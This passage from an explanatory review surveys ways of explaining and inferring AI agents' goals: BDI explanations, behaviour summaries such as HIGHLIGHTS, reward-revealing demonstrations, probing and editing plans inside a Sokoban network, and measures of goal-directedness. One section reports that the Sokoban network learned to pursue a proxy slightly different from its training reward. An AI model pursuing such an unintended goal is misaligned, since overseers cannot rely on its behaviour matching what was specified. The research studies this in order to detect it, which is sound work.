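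Wang and colleagues described six household situations like this to 33 people, who each responded to at least three. People rated how surprised they were by the robot's action and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point on the five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. They then rated six explanations of each action:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
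|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and an unnecessary later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only a high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

Unlike the listeners in the earlier studies, these listeners already knew the robot's high-level goal, so the low score for goals doesn't necessarily contradict those studies. Someone who has just asked a robot to load the dishwasher wants to know why it has left the cups on the table.

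Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms for BDI robots, the first of which determines when the robot should explain an action. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it explains each new pair of consecutive actions only once. The lists can differ between users, because a person who asked the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there and another member of the household may not.

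This is a very simple version of the observer's model, and it can miss actions that surprise the user. After one explanation, the robot assumes that the user will always expect it to drive to the dishwasher at that point, even when the door is already open and the trip is puzzling for another reason. It also assumes that the user remembers the explanation.

The second algorithm decides what to say:

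1. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt the larger plans to which the action belongs.
2. It looks ahead through the current plan for the first action that will change one of those conditions.
3. It returns the conditions, together with the steps up to and including that action.

In the example, the condition is that the dishwasher door is closed, and the robot changes it by opening the door. The robot can therefore say that the door is closed and that it is going over to open it. This explanation names a belief and a later step. The step is useful here because driving to the dishwasher makes little sense unless the robot is going to open the door.

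The user might still wonder why the robot didn't bring the cups along. One of the longer explanations in the survey explained that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding things. Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms in a simulated household but haven't yet tested the resulting explanations on users.

### Narrower questions, shorter answers

A user who asks a more specific question makes the selection easier. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, returns to the coffee agent, which has now fetched its own staff card and got coffee from the kitchen. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons:

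- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of these reasons remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The program finds the point in the tree where the two actions branch apart and drops every goal above both, since wanting kitchen coffee would have been a reason to get either card. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, assuming the user would have asked about those if they had been surprising. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the program works out which alternatives were possible and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them.

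Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. When full explanations contained more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same, however long the full ones were.

A survey then compared three groups, who received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Participants read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff excluded people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 of the 161 respondents for analysis.

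Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, both medians were between 3.0 and 3.2, though the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to the robot and which to the drone. The contrastive group also felt they understood the system better in one of the six situations and were more confident that it had acted correctly in two. One result out of six is weak evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding, especially because participants rated their own understanding.

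People didn't consistently prefer the shorter, contrastive explanations. At the end of the survey, everyone compared both versions for all six situations. They preferred the contrastive version in two, the full version in two and neither in the other two. In one situation where they preferred the full version, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". That explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but not why it did the flip at that moment. Only the full version included that reason, which was that the first side was ready.

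In the other, the drone's battery was low and it moved towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it moved instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. This left out the low battery, which most people would probably want to know about. A contrastive explanation therefore works only if the agent compares its action with the right alternative, and Winikoff suggests letting the user name that alternative.

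### When an explanation doesn't help

In the same survey, neither type of explanation significantly increased trust over giving no explanation. Median trust without an explanation was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, slightly higher than with full explanations. In two of the six situations, people given no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given a full one.

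Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Some were certainly tedious. When the robot took ingredients from a cupboard, it gave five reasons, including that it had not collected the ingredients and that it had not collected everything it needed. In two situations where the drone's job was to deliver supplies, the full explanations cited a task "to guide the first responder", apparently by mistake. The contrastive versions left that task out, which could have made them seem more trustworthy for a reason unrelated to length.

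Explanations can also change what people do in ways the designer didn't intend. Kaptein, in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, reports that in some cases children followed a robot's suggestions more often when it didn't explain them. The robot was part of a system that helped children with diabetes learn about their condition, and 48 children used it at home for two and a half to three months. Children who heard what a task was meant to teach may have decided that they already knew it and skipped the task.

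Neither trust nor obedience alone is a good measure of an explanation. All the systems in Winikoff's survey behaved sensibly, so higher trust in them was appropriate. The survey didn't test whether the same explanations would help people notice a system behaving badly.

### Why these explanations can be faithful

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it cites contributed to the agent's choice. Some earlier training systems could not guarantee this. Harbers and colleagues mention Debrief, a 1994 program that inferred what a virtual character must have believed, without access to its actual beliefs. A BDI agent can do better because it can log its beliefs, goals and actions, and draw its explanation from the items that determined its behaviour.

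Even then, the explanation depends on how the programmer arranged and named those items. Harbers and colleagues show that two trees can produce the same behaviour but different explanations, because the same action sits under a different goal in each. If a cook's tree puts "cycle to the shop" under "go to the shop", the explanation will be that the cook cycled to the shop because it wanted to go to the shop. The goal one level up, to buy ingredients, would be a more informative explanation.

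They also suggest adding background beliefs that the agent always holds and that never change what it does, so that it can mention them in explanations. Mentioning these beliefs may help a trainee, but the explanation is then no longer purely a record of how the agent made its choice.

The method doesn't work for an agent that learned its behaviour through training, because it may have no separately stored goal or belief to look up. Winikoff suggests building a graph of such an agent's observed behaviour and using it to attribute beliefs and intentions to the agent. The answers could look just like those of the coffee agent, but they would be inferred from behaviour, as in inverse planning, and could be wrong in the same ways. A language model can write "I went to the shop because Ann was out", but the sentence alone doesn't show that Ann's absence affected its choice.

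## Can well-chosen examples of behaviour explain an agent?

Well-chosen examples of behaviour can help people tell a better agent from a worse one and decide when to take over from an agent. They show an agent's goal less reliably, and they can leave out the failures that matter most.

People can watch what an agent does even when it has no stored goals or beliefs for an explanation to cite. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue that researchers should study AI agents partly as they study people and animals, by observing them systematically and running experiments on them. They present this as a complement to looking inside a model.

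Most research on choosing examples concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that designers assign to outcomes, such as points for eating a pellet in a game. Many of these programs learn action values, where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s.

### Picking out the moments that matter

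Someone who watches a self-driving car for an hour may see nothing but a traffic jam. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, propose something closer to the videos that sports scouts make of players, except that the clips should show failures as well as successes. Their program looks for states in which the choice of action makes a large difference:

importance of state s = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

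Suppose a car can brake, change lanes or carry on, and these actions have values of 10, 9 and −5. The importance is 10 − (−5), or 15. On an empty road the values might be 10, 9 and 8, so the importance would be 2. The program would show how the car acts in the first situation and skip the second.

The program builds the summary while the agent runs:

1. It runs 50 simulations and calculates the importance of each state the agent reaches.
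2. It keeps the five most important states, and drops the least important of them whenever a higher-scoring one turns up.
3. It saves a clip of 40 consecutive states around each one, so that viewers can see what led up to the choice and what followed.
4. It leaves a gap between clips so that they don't overlap.

Selecting states only by importance can produce five clips of nearly the same narrow escape. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

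Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that had trained on a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips misled viewers, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and some viewers expected the ghosts to catch it.

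In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips. Removing near-duplicates helped further when people compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose between the middle agent and the best one, but they were no more confident than with random clips. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise how much it has left out. The task measured only whether people could spot the better player, and they already knew that the agents were trying to score points.

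### Examples that reveal the reward

A passenger in a self-driving car may want to know how it will behave in traffic it hasn't met yet. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, reason that passengers could anticipate this if they understood how the car weighs safety against speed. The researchers therefore look for examples from which a viewer can infer the car's reward function. The car always drives to maximise its reward, without the exaggeration used in legible motion, and the program chooses only which traffic situations to show.

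A cautious car and an aggressive one would change lanes in the same way on an empty road, so that example reveals little about either. If another car is alongside, the aggressive car speeds up and cuts in, while the cautious one brakes and merges behind.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to other cars, acceleration and distance from the goal:

reward = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …

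The program simulates a viewer who uses inverse planning to work out the weights, θ. It picks one example at a time, choosing the one that most increases the probability the viewer assigns to the true weights.

A simpler case shows how examples narrow down a weight. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) describes a package-delivery robot that must weigh avoiding mud against taking fewer steps. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each step carries a penalty of 1. If the robot walks two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the penalty for crossing it must be at least 2. If it then crosses a similar patch instead of walking four extra steps, the penalty is at most 4. Together the examples put the penalty between 2 and 4, while either one alone would give only one of those limits. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) likewise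 treats each demonstration as a constraint on the weights.

In the driving task, a viewer who reasoned perfectly would need only one example, because any other weights the program considered would have produced a slightly different path. People can't detect such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of an imperfect viewer. In the most successful model, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if it would have produced a path that looks clearly different from the one shown.

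Huang and colleagues tested the examples on 161 people, who watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants then predicted which of four paths the car would take in six new situations and rated their confidence. Examples chosen for the best model of an imperfect viewer led to better scores than the example chosen for a perfect viewer (p = 0.025). This p-value probably overstates the evidence, because they selected that model after seeing which of the five did best. The model's examples also did not significantly outperform eight examples from random situations (p = 0.23).

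The likely reason is that people generalised too far. If they had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one, they tended to think it always merged in front. They did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging. When the program added examples until each of the car's strategies had appeared, its choices narrowly outperformed random ones (p = 0.049, without a correction for the number of tests). Simply showing more examples made no difference.

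Viewers might also learn a rule such as "this car brakes when the gap is small" without working out what the car values, so correct predictions are only indirect evidence that they have understood its goal. A fixed set of examples also can't adapt to a viewer who has drawn the wrong conclusion. The package robot deals with this by testing the viewer between demonstrations and correcting its model of what they believe.

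### Knowing when to take over

A person who supervises an agent needs to know which situations it can handle. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people how the agent acts in its critical states, where the best action is much better than an action picked at random. They measure this by subtracting the average action value from the highest. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used yet another measure for Pac-Man, the gap between the best action and the second best. The choice of measure affects which moments viewers see:

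| Values of the three actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, −5 | 15 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 10, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, −5, −5 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

In the top row the agent has to avoid one bad action, and in the bottom row only one action is safe. The original HIGHLIGHTS formula gives both states the same score, although the bottom one is a much harder test of the agent.

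Huang and colleagues first showed 72 people made-up sets of critical states for the video game Pong, each with at most one error. People trusted the policy much less if they saw it move the paddle the wrong way. They did not rate it significantly lower when a critical state was missing from the set. This is worrying because a missing state may mean the agent never learned that the situation matters.

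In the main study, 60 people judged two trained driving policies, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Each person saw critical states, random states or a one-minute video of each policy, then rated how likely they would be to take over in various situations. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They also rated the worse policy as less trustworthy, but that difference was not significant. They were less willing than the other groups to take over from either policy, so the critical states seem to have increased their reliance on the worse policy too.

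### What the examples leave out

A summary can include a failure only if it occurs while the program is recording. If an agent fails once in 1,000 games, the chance that 50 simulated games include a failure is about 5 per cent. The program may leave out even a recorded failure, because it scores each moment with the agent's own action values. A car that has never learned to watch for pedestrians away from crossings may give nearly equal values to braking and driving on when one steps out, so the moment would get a low score. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent's values may not identify the states that people consider important.

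Summaries of different agents can also look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents often agree about which moments are important, such as reaching a goal or escaping danger, and may act similarly in those moments even when their overall ability differs greatly. It proposes showing the states in which two agents would choose different actions. But this requires a second agent. And if two agents with different goals act the same way in every available situation, no selection of examples can tell them apart.

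Viewers may not notice the point of a clip. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that, during the development of similar videos, people sometimes couldn't tell which part of the behaviour a video was highlighting. This is a particular problem when the agent's behaviour changes from one moment to the next.

For a team of robots, a summary that shows each robot's most likely behaviour side by side can mislead. Two robots may each go to the kitchen more often than anywhere else, yet never go there together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) instead summarise the order of tasks and which agents cooperate on them. In a study with 20 people, participants answered questions about the team more accurately with these summaries than with side-by-side ones.

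### Spotting a change for the worse

Comparing two agents is most useful when one is an updated version of the other. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a new policy, which could be better or worse than the old one. Most participants saw the two policies side by side before deciding whether to accept the change. Some saw them on the grid where they had just corrected the agent, some on a random grid, and some on the grid where the policies' scores differed most.

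When the new policy was worse overall, people who saw the grid with the largest difference correctly rejected it 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the grid they had corrected. People who saw the grid they had corrected were better at judging whether an improved policy had improved on that grid (89.8 against 77.7 per cent). Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw (4.90 and 4.98 out of 7), so satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in their decisions.

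The program used the true scoring rule to find the most revealing grid. Outside an experiment, people often correct an agent because nobody has managed to write down what they want, so a program would have to choose examples using an imperfect measure of success.

### Adding reasons to the examples

If clips don't make an agent's priorities clear, the program can show where its action values come from. Septon and colleagues trained agents that learned a separate value for each part of the reward:

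Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) for part 1 + Q(s, a) for part 2 + …

One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Bars on the screen showed how much each part contributed to the value of an action. Participants had to work out the priorities of several agents in a driving simulator and in Pac-Man. The bars helped more than HIGHLIGHTS in both. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pac-Man, and combining it with the bars was useful when agents' priorities differed only slightly. No video of the car would show what the bars show, which counts against the idea that watching an agent is enough. However, designers have to train the agent in this way from the start.

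A language model can instead turn many episodes into a short description. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a system that records in words what an agent sees, what it does and the rewards it receives, then has GPT-4 Turbo summarise the record. Of 192 people who compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos of an agent in a maze-like game, 75.5 per cent preferred the text. But participants were about equally good at matching either kind of summary to a video of the right agent. For one of the three agents, people who read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

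Some participants liked the text because it seemed to give reasons. One of them, quoted in an earlier account of the study (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), called the information in the summary "objective" and their own interpretation of the video subjective. But the summary was also an interpretation of behaviour, because the language model had no access to whatever inside the agent produced its actions.

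The system's summary of an agent that picked its actions at random in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, shows the risk. The summary correctly described the agent's behaviour as repetitive and ineffective, but attributed this to "a lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures". It also described the agent as trying to make things without understanding what they required. The agent had no strategy to adapt and wasn't trying to make anything. Even so, the experts who checked the summaries against videos accepted a larger share of the points in this summary than in any other (93 per cent, counting partial matches as half). A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes about what happened, but it could still attribute intentions that the record doesn't support.

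Asking people to predict an agent's behaviour is a stricter test than asking which summary they prefer. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, 2026) reports that people and language models predicted an agent's decisions more accurately with its explanations than with those from several other methods. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes testing whether an explanation reveals a goal by training several agents in the same environment with different rewards, then asking people to pick each agent's goal from a list. The researchers can check the answers because they know which reward each agent was trained on. People who meet an unfamiliar agent outside such a study have no list of possible goals to choose from.

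## Can a plan be read from inside a neural network?

Researchers can read a plan from inside some neural networks, and in one well-studied agent, changing the plan also changes the behaviour. But they first have to guess what form the plan takes, and a network doesn't always act on the plan it contains.

The question arises with agents that learn only from reward. Some reinforcement learning programs have an explicit model of their world and a search procedure that tries out moves in it, so designers know where to find the programs' plans. A model-free agent has no such model and, unlike the coffee agent, no library of plans. It is a network that turns an observation into an action, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers it uses in every calculation) to make rewarded actions more likely. Yet some model-free agents act as if they plan, for example by solving more puzzles when they have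 extra time before the first move. They may be planning, or they may have learned many rules of thumb that produce behaviour resembling planning.

### The puzzle and the agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

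The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It carries its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, from one moment to the next, so it can build on its earlier work. It has three layers and passes through them three times before each move, and each pass is called a "tick". Every layer keeps a grid of activations that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square. After training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of puzzles it had not seen.

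Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

### Decoding the plan

Researchers have looked for plans using linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. This is very little computation, so if the probe's answers are accurate, the network has probably already computed them.

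Bush and colleagues trained probes to answer two questions about every square of the board:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square?

The possible labels were up, down, left, right and never, and the correct one depended on what the agent later did in the same game. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on data from 3,000 games and tested them on data from another 1,000. They also trained baseline probes that took the board itself as input instead of the activations.

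The table shows the probes' F1 scores, averaged over the four directions. F1 combines how often a probe is right when it gives an answer with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The averages exclude "never", which is the correct answer for most squares and easy to guess.

| What the probe predicts | What it sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
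| Agent's next step | One square | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Agent's next step | 3 by 3 squares | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Next push of a box | One square | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Next push of a box | 3 by 3 squares | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

A probe given a single square of the board gets little information beyond whether there is a box on it, so its low score is expected. The probes given nine squares make a fairer comparison, and the activations are still far more informative than the board. The activations for a single square already contain most of the information, so the network seems to store its prediction of what will happen on each square in the matching part of its own grid.

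Together, the probes' answers form a map of arrows that mostly run from boxes to targets. The map doesn't show which box the agent will move first, so it isn't quite a sequence of actions. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for this had 10,240 weights, compared with 160 for a probe that reads one square, but did only slightly better than the baseline, so the researchers rejected the idea.

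### Plans the agent abandons

Bush and colleagues decoded the map at every tick, which let them watch plans develop. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, a process computer scientists call bidirectional search. Often several routes grew at once.

Some routes later disappeared. In one puzzle, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced the short one. In other puzzles, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then found another target for one of them.

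Someone watching only the agent's behaviour would have seen the box go the long way round. They might have worked out that the corridor was a trap, but they couldn't have known that the agent had considered it. Inverse planning compares an agent's path with others it could have taken, whereas the decoded maps show some of the alternatives the agent itself represented.

Bush and colleagues also changed puzzles during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent changed its plan in only three of five examples. The network formed routes even on boards from which they had removed the agent, where nothing could be pushed.

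These are chosen examples from puzzles designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent evaluates its plans. A more systematic test used puzzles with a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto the nearby target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for up to five steps at the start, which gave it extra ticks. With corridors 2 squares long, it solved at least half of the puzzles without extra time. With corridors 14 squares long, it needed three extra steps to solve that many. We would expect this if a search had to work back from the far end before the agent could discover the problem.

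### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the decoded plans affect behaviour, researchers carry out interventions, in which they alter the activations and see what the agent does. Each answer a probe can give has its own set of 32 weights, one for each activation on a square. Adding these weights to the activations pushes the network towards that answer:

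new activations for a square = old activations + the probe's weights for the chosen answer

Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short path and its weights for the appropriate direction on the first square of the long path. They did the same in another 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for a box. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle the long way. For comparison, they added weights from untrained, random probes.

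| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and some random probes did much better than others, so almost any disturbance may sometimes divert the agent. But the trained probes did much better in every layer. The plan that Bush and colleagues decoded after an intervention usually took the long route, so the agent seemed to be following a new plan.

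It is easier to make an agent play worse than to make it play better, so the researchers also tried to help it. They used 200 corridor puzzles that the agent could not solve without extra time. Adding a probe's weights on one or two squares enabled it to solve puzzles it otherwise failed. Better play is stronger evidence than worse play that the agent uses the decoded plans, because random damage would rarely produce the right solution.

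### How the network builds a plan

The probes show what the plan is but not how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the weights of another DRC network trained on Sokoban. This network also has 32 activations per square in each of its three layers, which makes 96 channels. Each channel is a grid with one number per square.

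Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it down. Anyone who knows the labels can read the plan without a probe. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

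The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from the values around it:

1. When a puzzle appears, the network activates path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen these paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than round a corner.
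3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path. The kernels also pass these values back along a dead end, which erases it and lets another branch grow.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Several experiments support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

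To test how the network erases dead ends, they found places where part of a path was about to disappear next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This saved the path 85.1 per cent of the time in the channels for later moves, but only 48.9 per cent of the time in those for the next few moves, probably because competition between routes also produces negative values there.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the agent's next action by editing the channels. This worked in 86.3 per cent of attempts with the channels for boxes and 53.2 per cent with those for the agent's own movement, which matter only when it isn't pushing a box. With earlier probes, the figures were 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. They explain that the earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore predict an agent's movements well and still be a poor guide to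 which activations cause them.

They also used the account to help repair a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and on much larger boards its paths faded before they could meet. Strengthening the kernels that maintain the paths let it solve a 40-by-40 puzzle. Four other separately trained networks had developed the same main mechanisms.

The network sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason. They also found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

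### From the plan to the goal

The training reward included a small penalty for every step, and the network usually chooses short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it chooses them because they are short. They gave the network two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares from the target. It chose the longer one. The network seems to choose whichever route connects first and most strongly, and short routes normally connect sooner.

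The network has therefore learned to pursue something slightly different from what the reward specified. The difference is harmless here, and ordinary games would rarely reveal it. The decoded plan didn't reveal it either. To find it, the researchers had to understand how the network chose between plans, then construct a case where choosing by length and choosing by speed of connection led to different plans.

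They could also assume that the agent was trying to put boxes on targets, because that is the aim of the game. A probe whose only outputs are four directions and "never" can't reveal any further purpose. Even if we decoded the office robot's route past every desk, we still wouldn't know whether it was delivering the mail or making a map.

### When the network ignores its plan

A chess network shows that an agent may work out a good plan and then do something else. Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program, but the network can also play on its own. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

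*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) fed the activations from each of the network's layers straight into the part that selects a move, to see which move the network would have made at that stage. In thousands of puzzles with one clearly winning move, the activations from an intermediate layer produced that move, but the network's final output was different.

The network had still looked ahead in these puzzles. Probes could decode the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. But the winning line usually involved giving up a piece, and the later layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, it found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

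The network represented the winning line but did not play it, so a prediction based on the decoded plan would have been wrong. The plan made the winning move more likely, but not by enough to determine the result. To predict what an agent will do, we also need to know what else affects its choice.

### Guessing what to look for

It made sense for Bush and colleagues to look for plans square by square, because Sokoban is played on a grid, a push affects only neighbouring squares, and the DRC network's internal state is also arranged as a grid. They found similar plans in a Sokoban network with no memory between moves, where the plan develops from layer to layer.

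Even for a similar game, the researchers had to guess again at what the agent represented. In a small version of Pac-Man, they first looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, as in Sokoban, and found little sign of it. After some experimenting, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the agent didn't plan.

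AI systems that do research face the same difficulty. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but not their findings. Chung had also worked on the original study. The teams recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of the original findings, but not the bidirectional search. Other AI research systems recovered 6 to 19 per cent, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on and built on those choices. The agents had no web access, but the models may have seen the original paper in training, so the 75.8 per cent figure may overstate how well they would do with a network that nobody has studied.

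The guessing is harder still with language models, because ordinary text has no board on which to look for arrows. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict the next few tokens (words or pieces of words) in general text, but by eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from how common each token is. Planning seems to depend on the task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found planning mechanisms in the Qwen-3 family of language models, with more planning in the larger models, but no single mechanism that served every task. A language-model agent that moves around a grid, such as the one in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), is closer to the Sokoban agent.

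Even when a probe can predict what a language model will write later, the model may not have planned it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the information a probe detects may reflect only anticipation, or may be useful for the word the model is producing now. For example, a model writing a recipe may represent that an oven is likely to come up because recipes often mention ovens. To show that the model is planning, researchers would need to change that representation and find that the steps leading up to the oven also change.

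## What shows the goal of a language-model agent: its actions, its activations or its written reasoning?

An agent's actions, activations and written reasoning each give only partial evidence of its goal. Its actions show how well a suspected goal predicts its behaviour, and its activations can show how it represents its situation. Its written reasoning may state a goal but can leave out what led to an action.

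A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, usually writes some reasoning, chooses an action (such as a move in a game or a computer command), and reads the result. Its instructions normally include a goal, so we want to know whether it is pursuing that goal and whether it is also pursuing anything else.

### Scoring a goal from actions

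MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. They score the mouse as follows:

1. They write the suspected goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
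2. They work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence, using the same exponential rule as inverse planning. A higher β means a more competent mouse.
3. They find the β that best predicts what the mouse did.
4. They take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actions, and subtract the same average for random choice.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model does the same, and the score is

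0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function predicts its behaviour perfectly when β is negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

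When nobody knows what the goal might be, a program can search through many utility functions and report the highest score. The result depends on which outcomes the utility functions can refer to. If they can refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because it does exactly what an agent that wanted to act that way would do. Scoring a language model on the goal of producing the text it produces would therefore be pointless. But if the search leaves out the outcome that matters to the agent, the score may be misleadingly low.

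The measure also can't distinguish an agent's ends from its means. Suppose an agent can affect next week's sales only through tomorrow's prices. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the prices as towards the sales. This is useful for getting early evidence that an agent has some goal, but it doesn't show why the agent wants those prices.

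### Not trying or not able?

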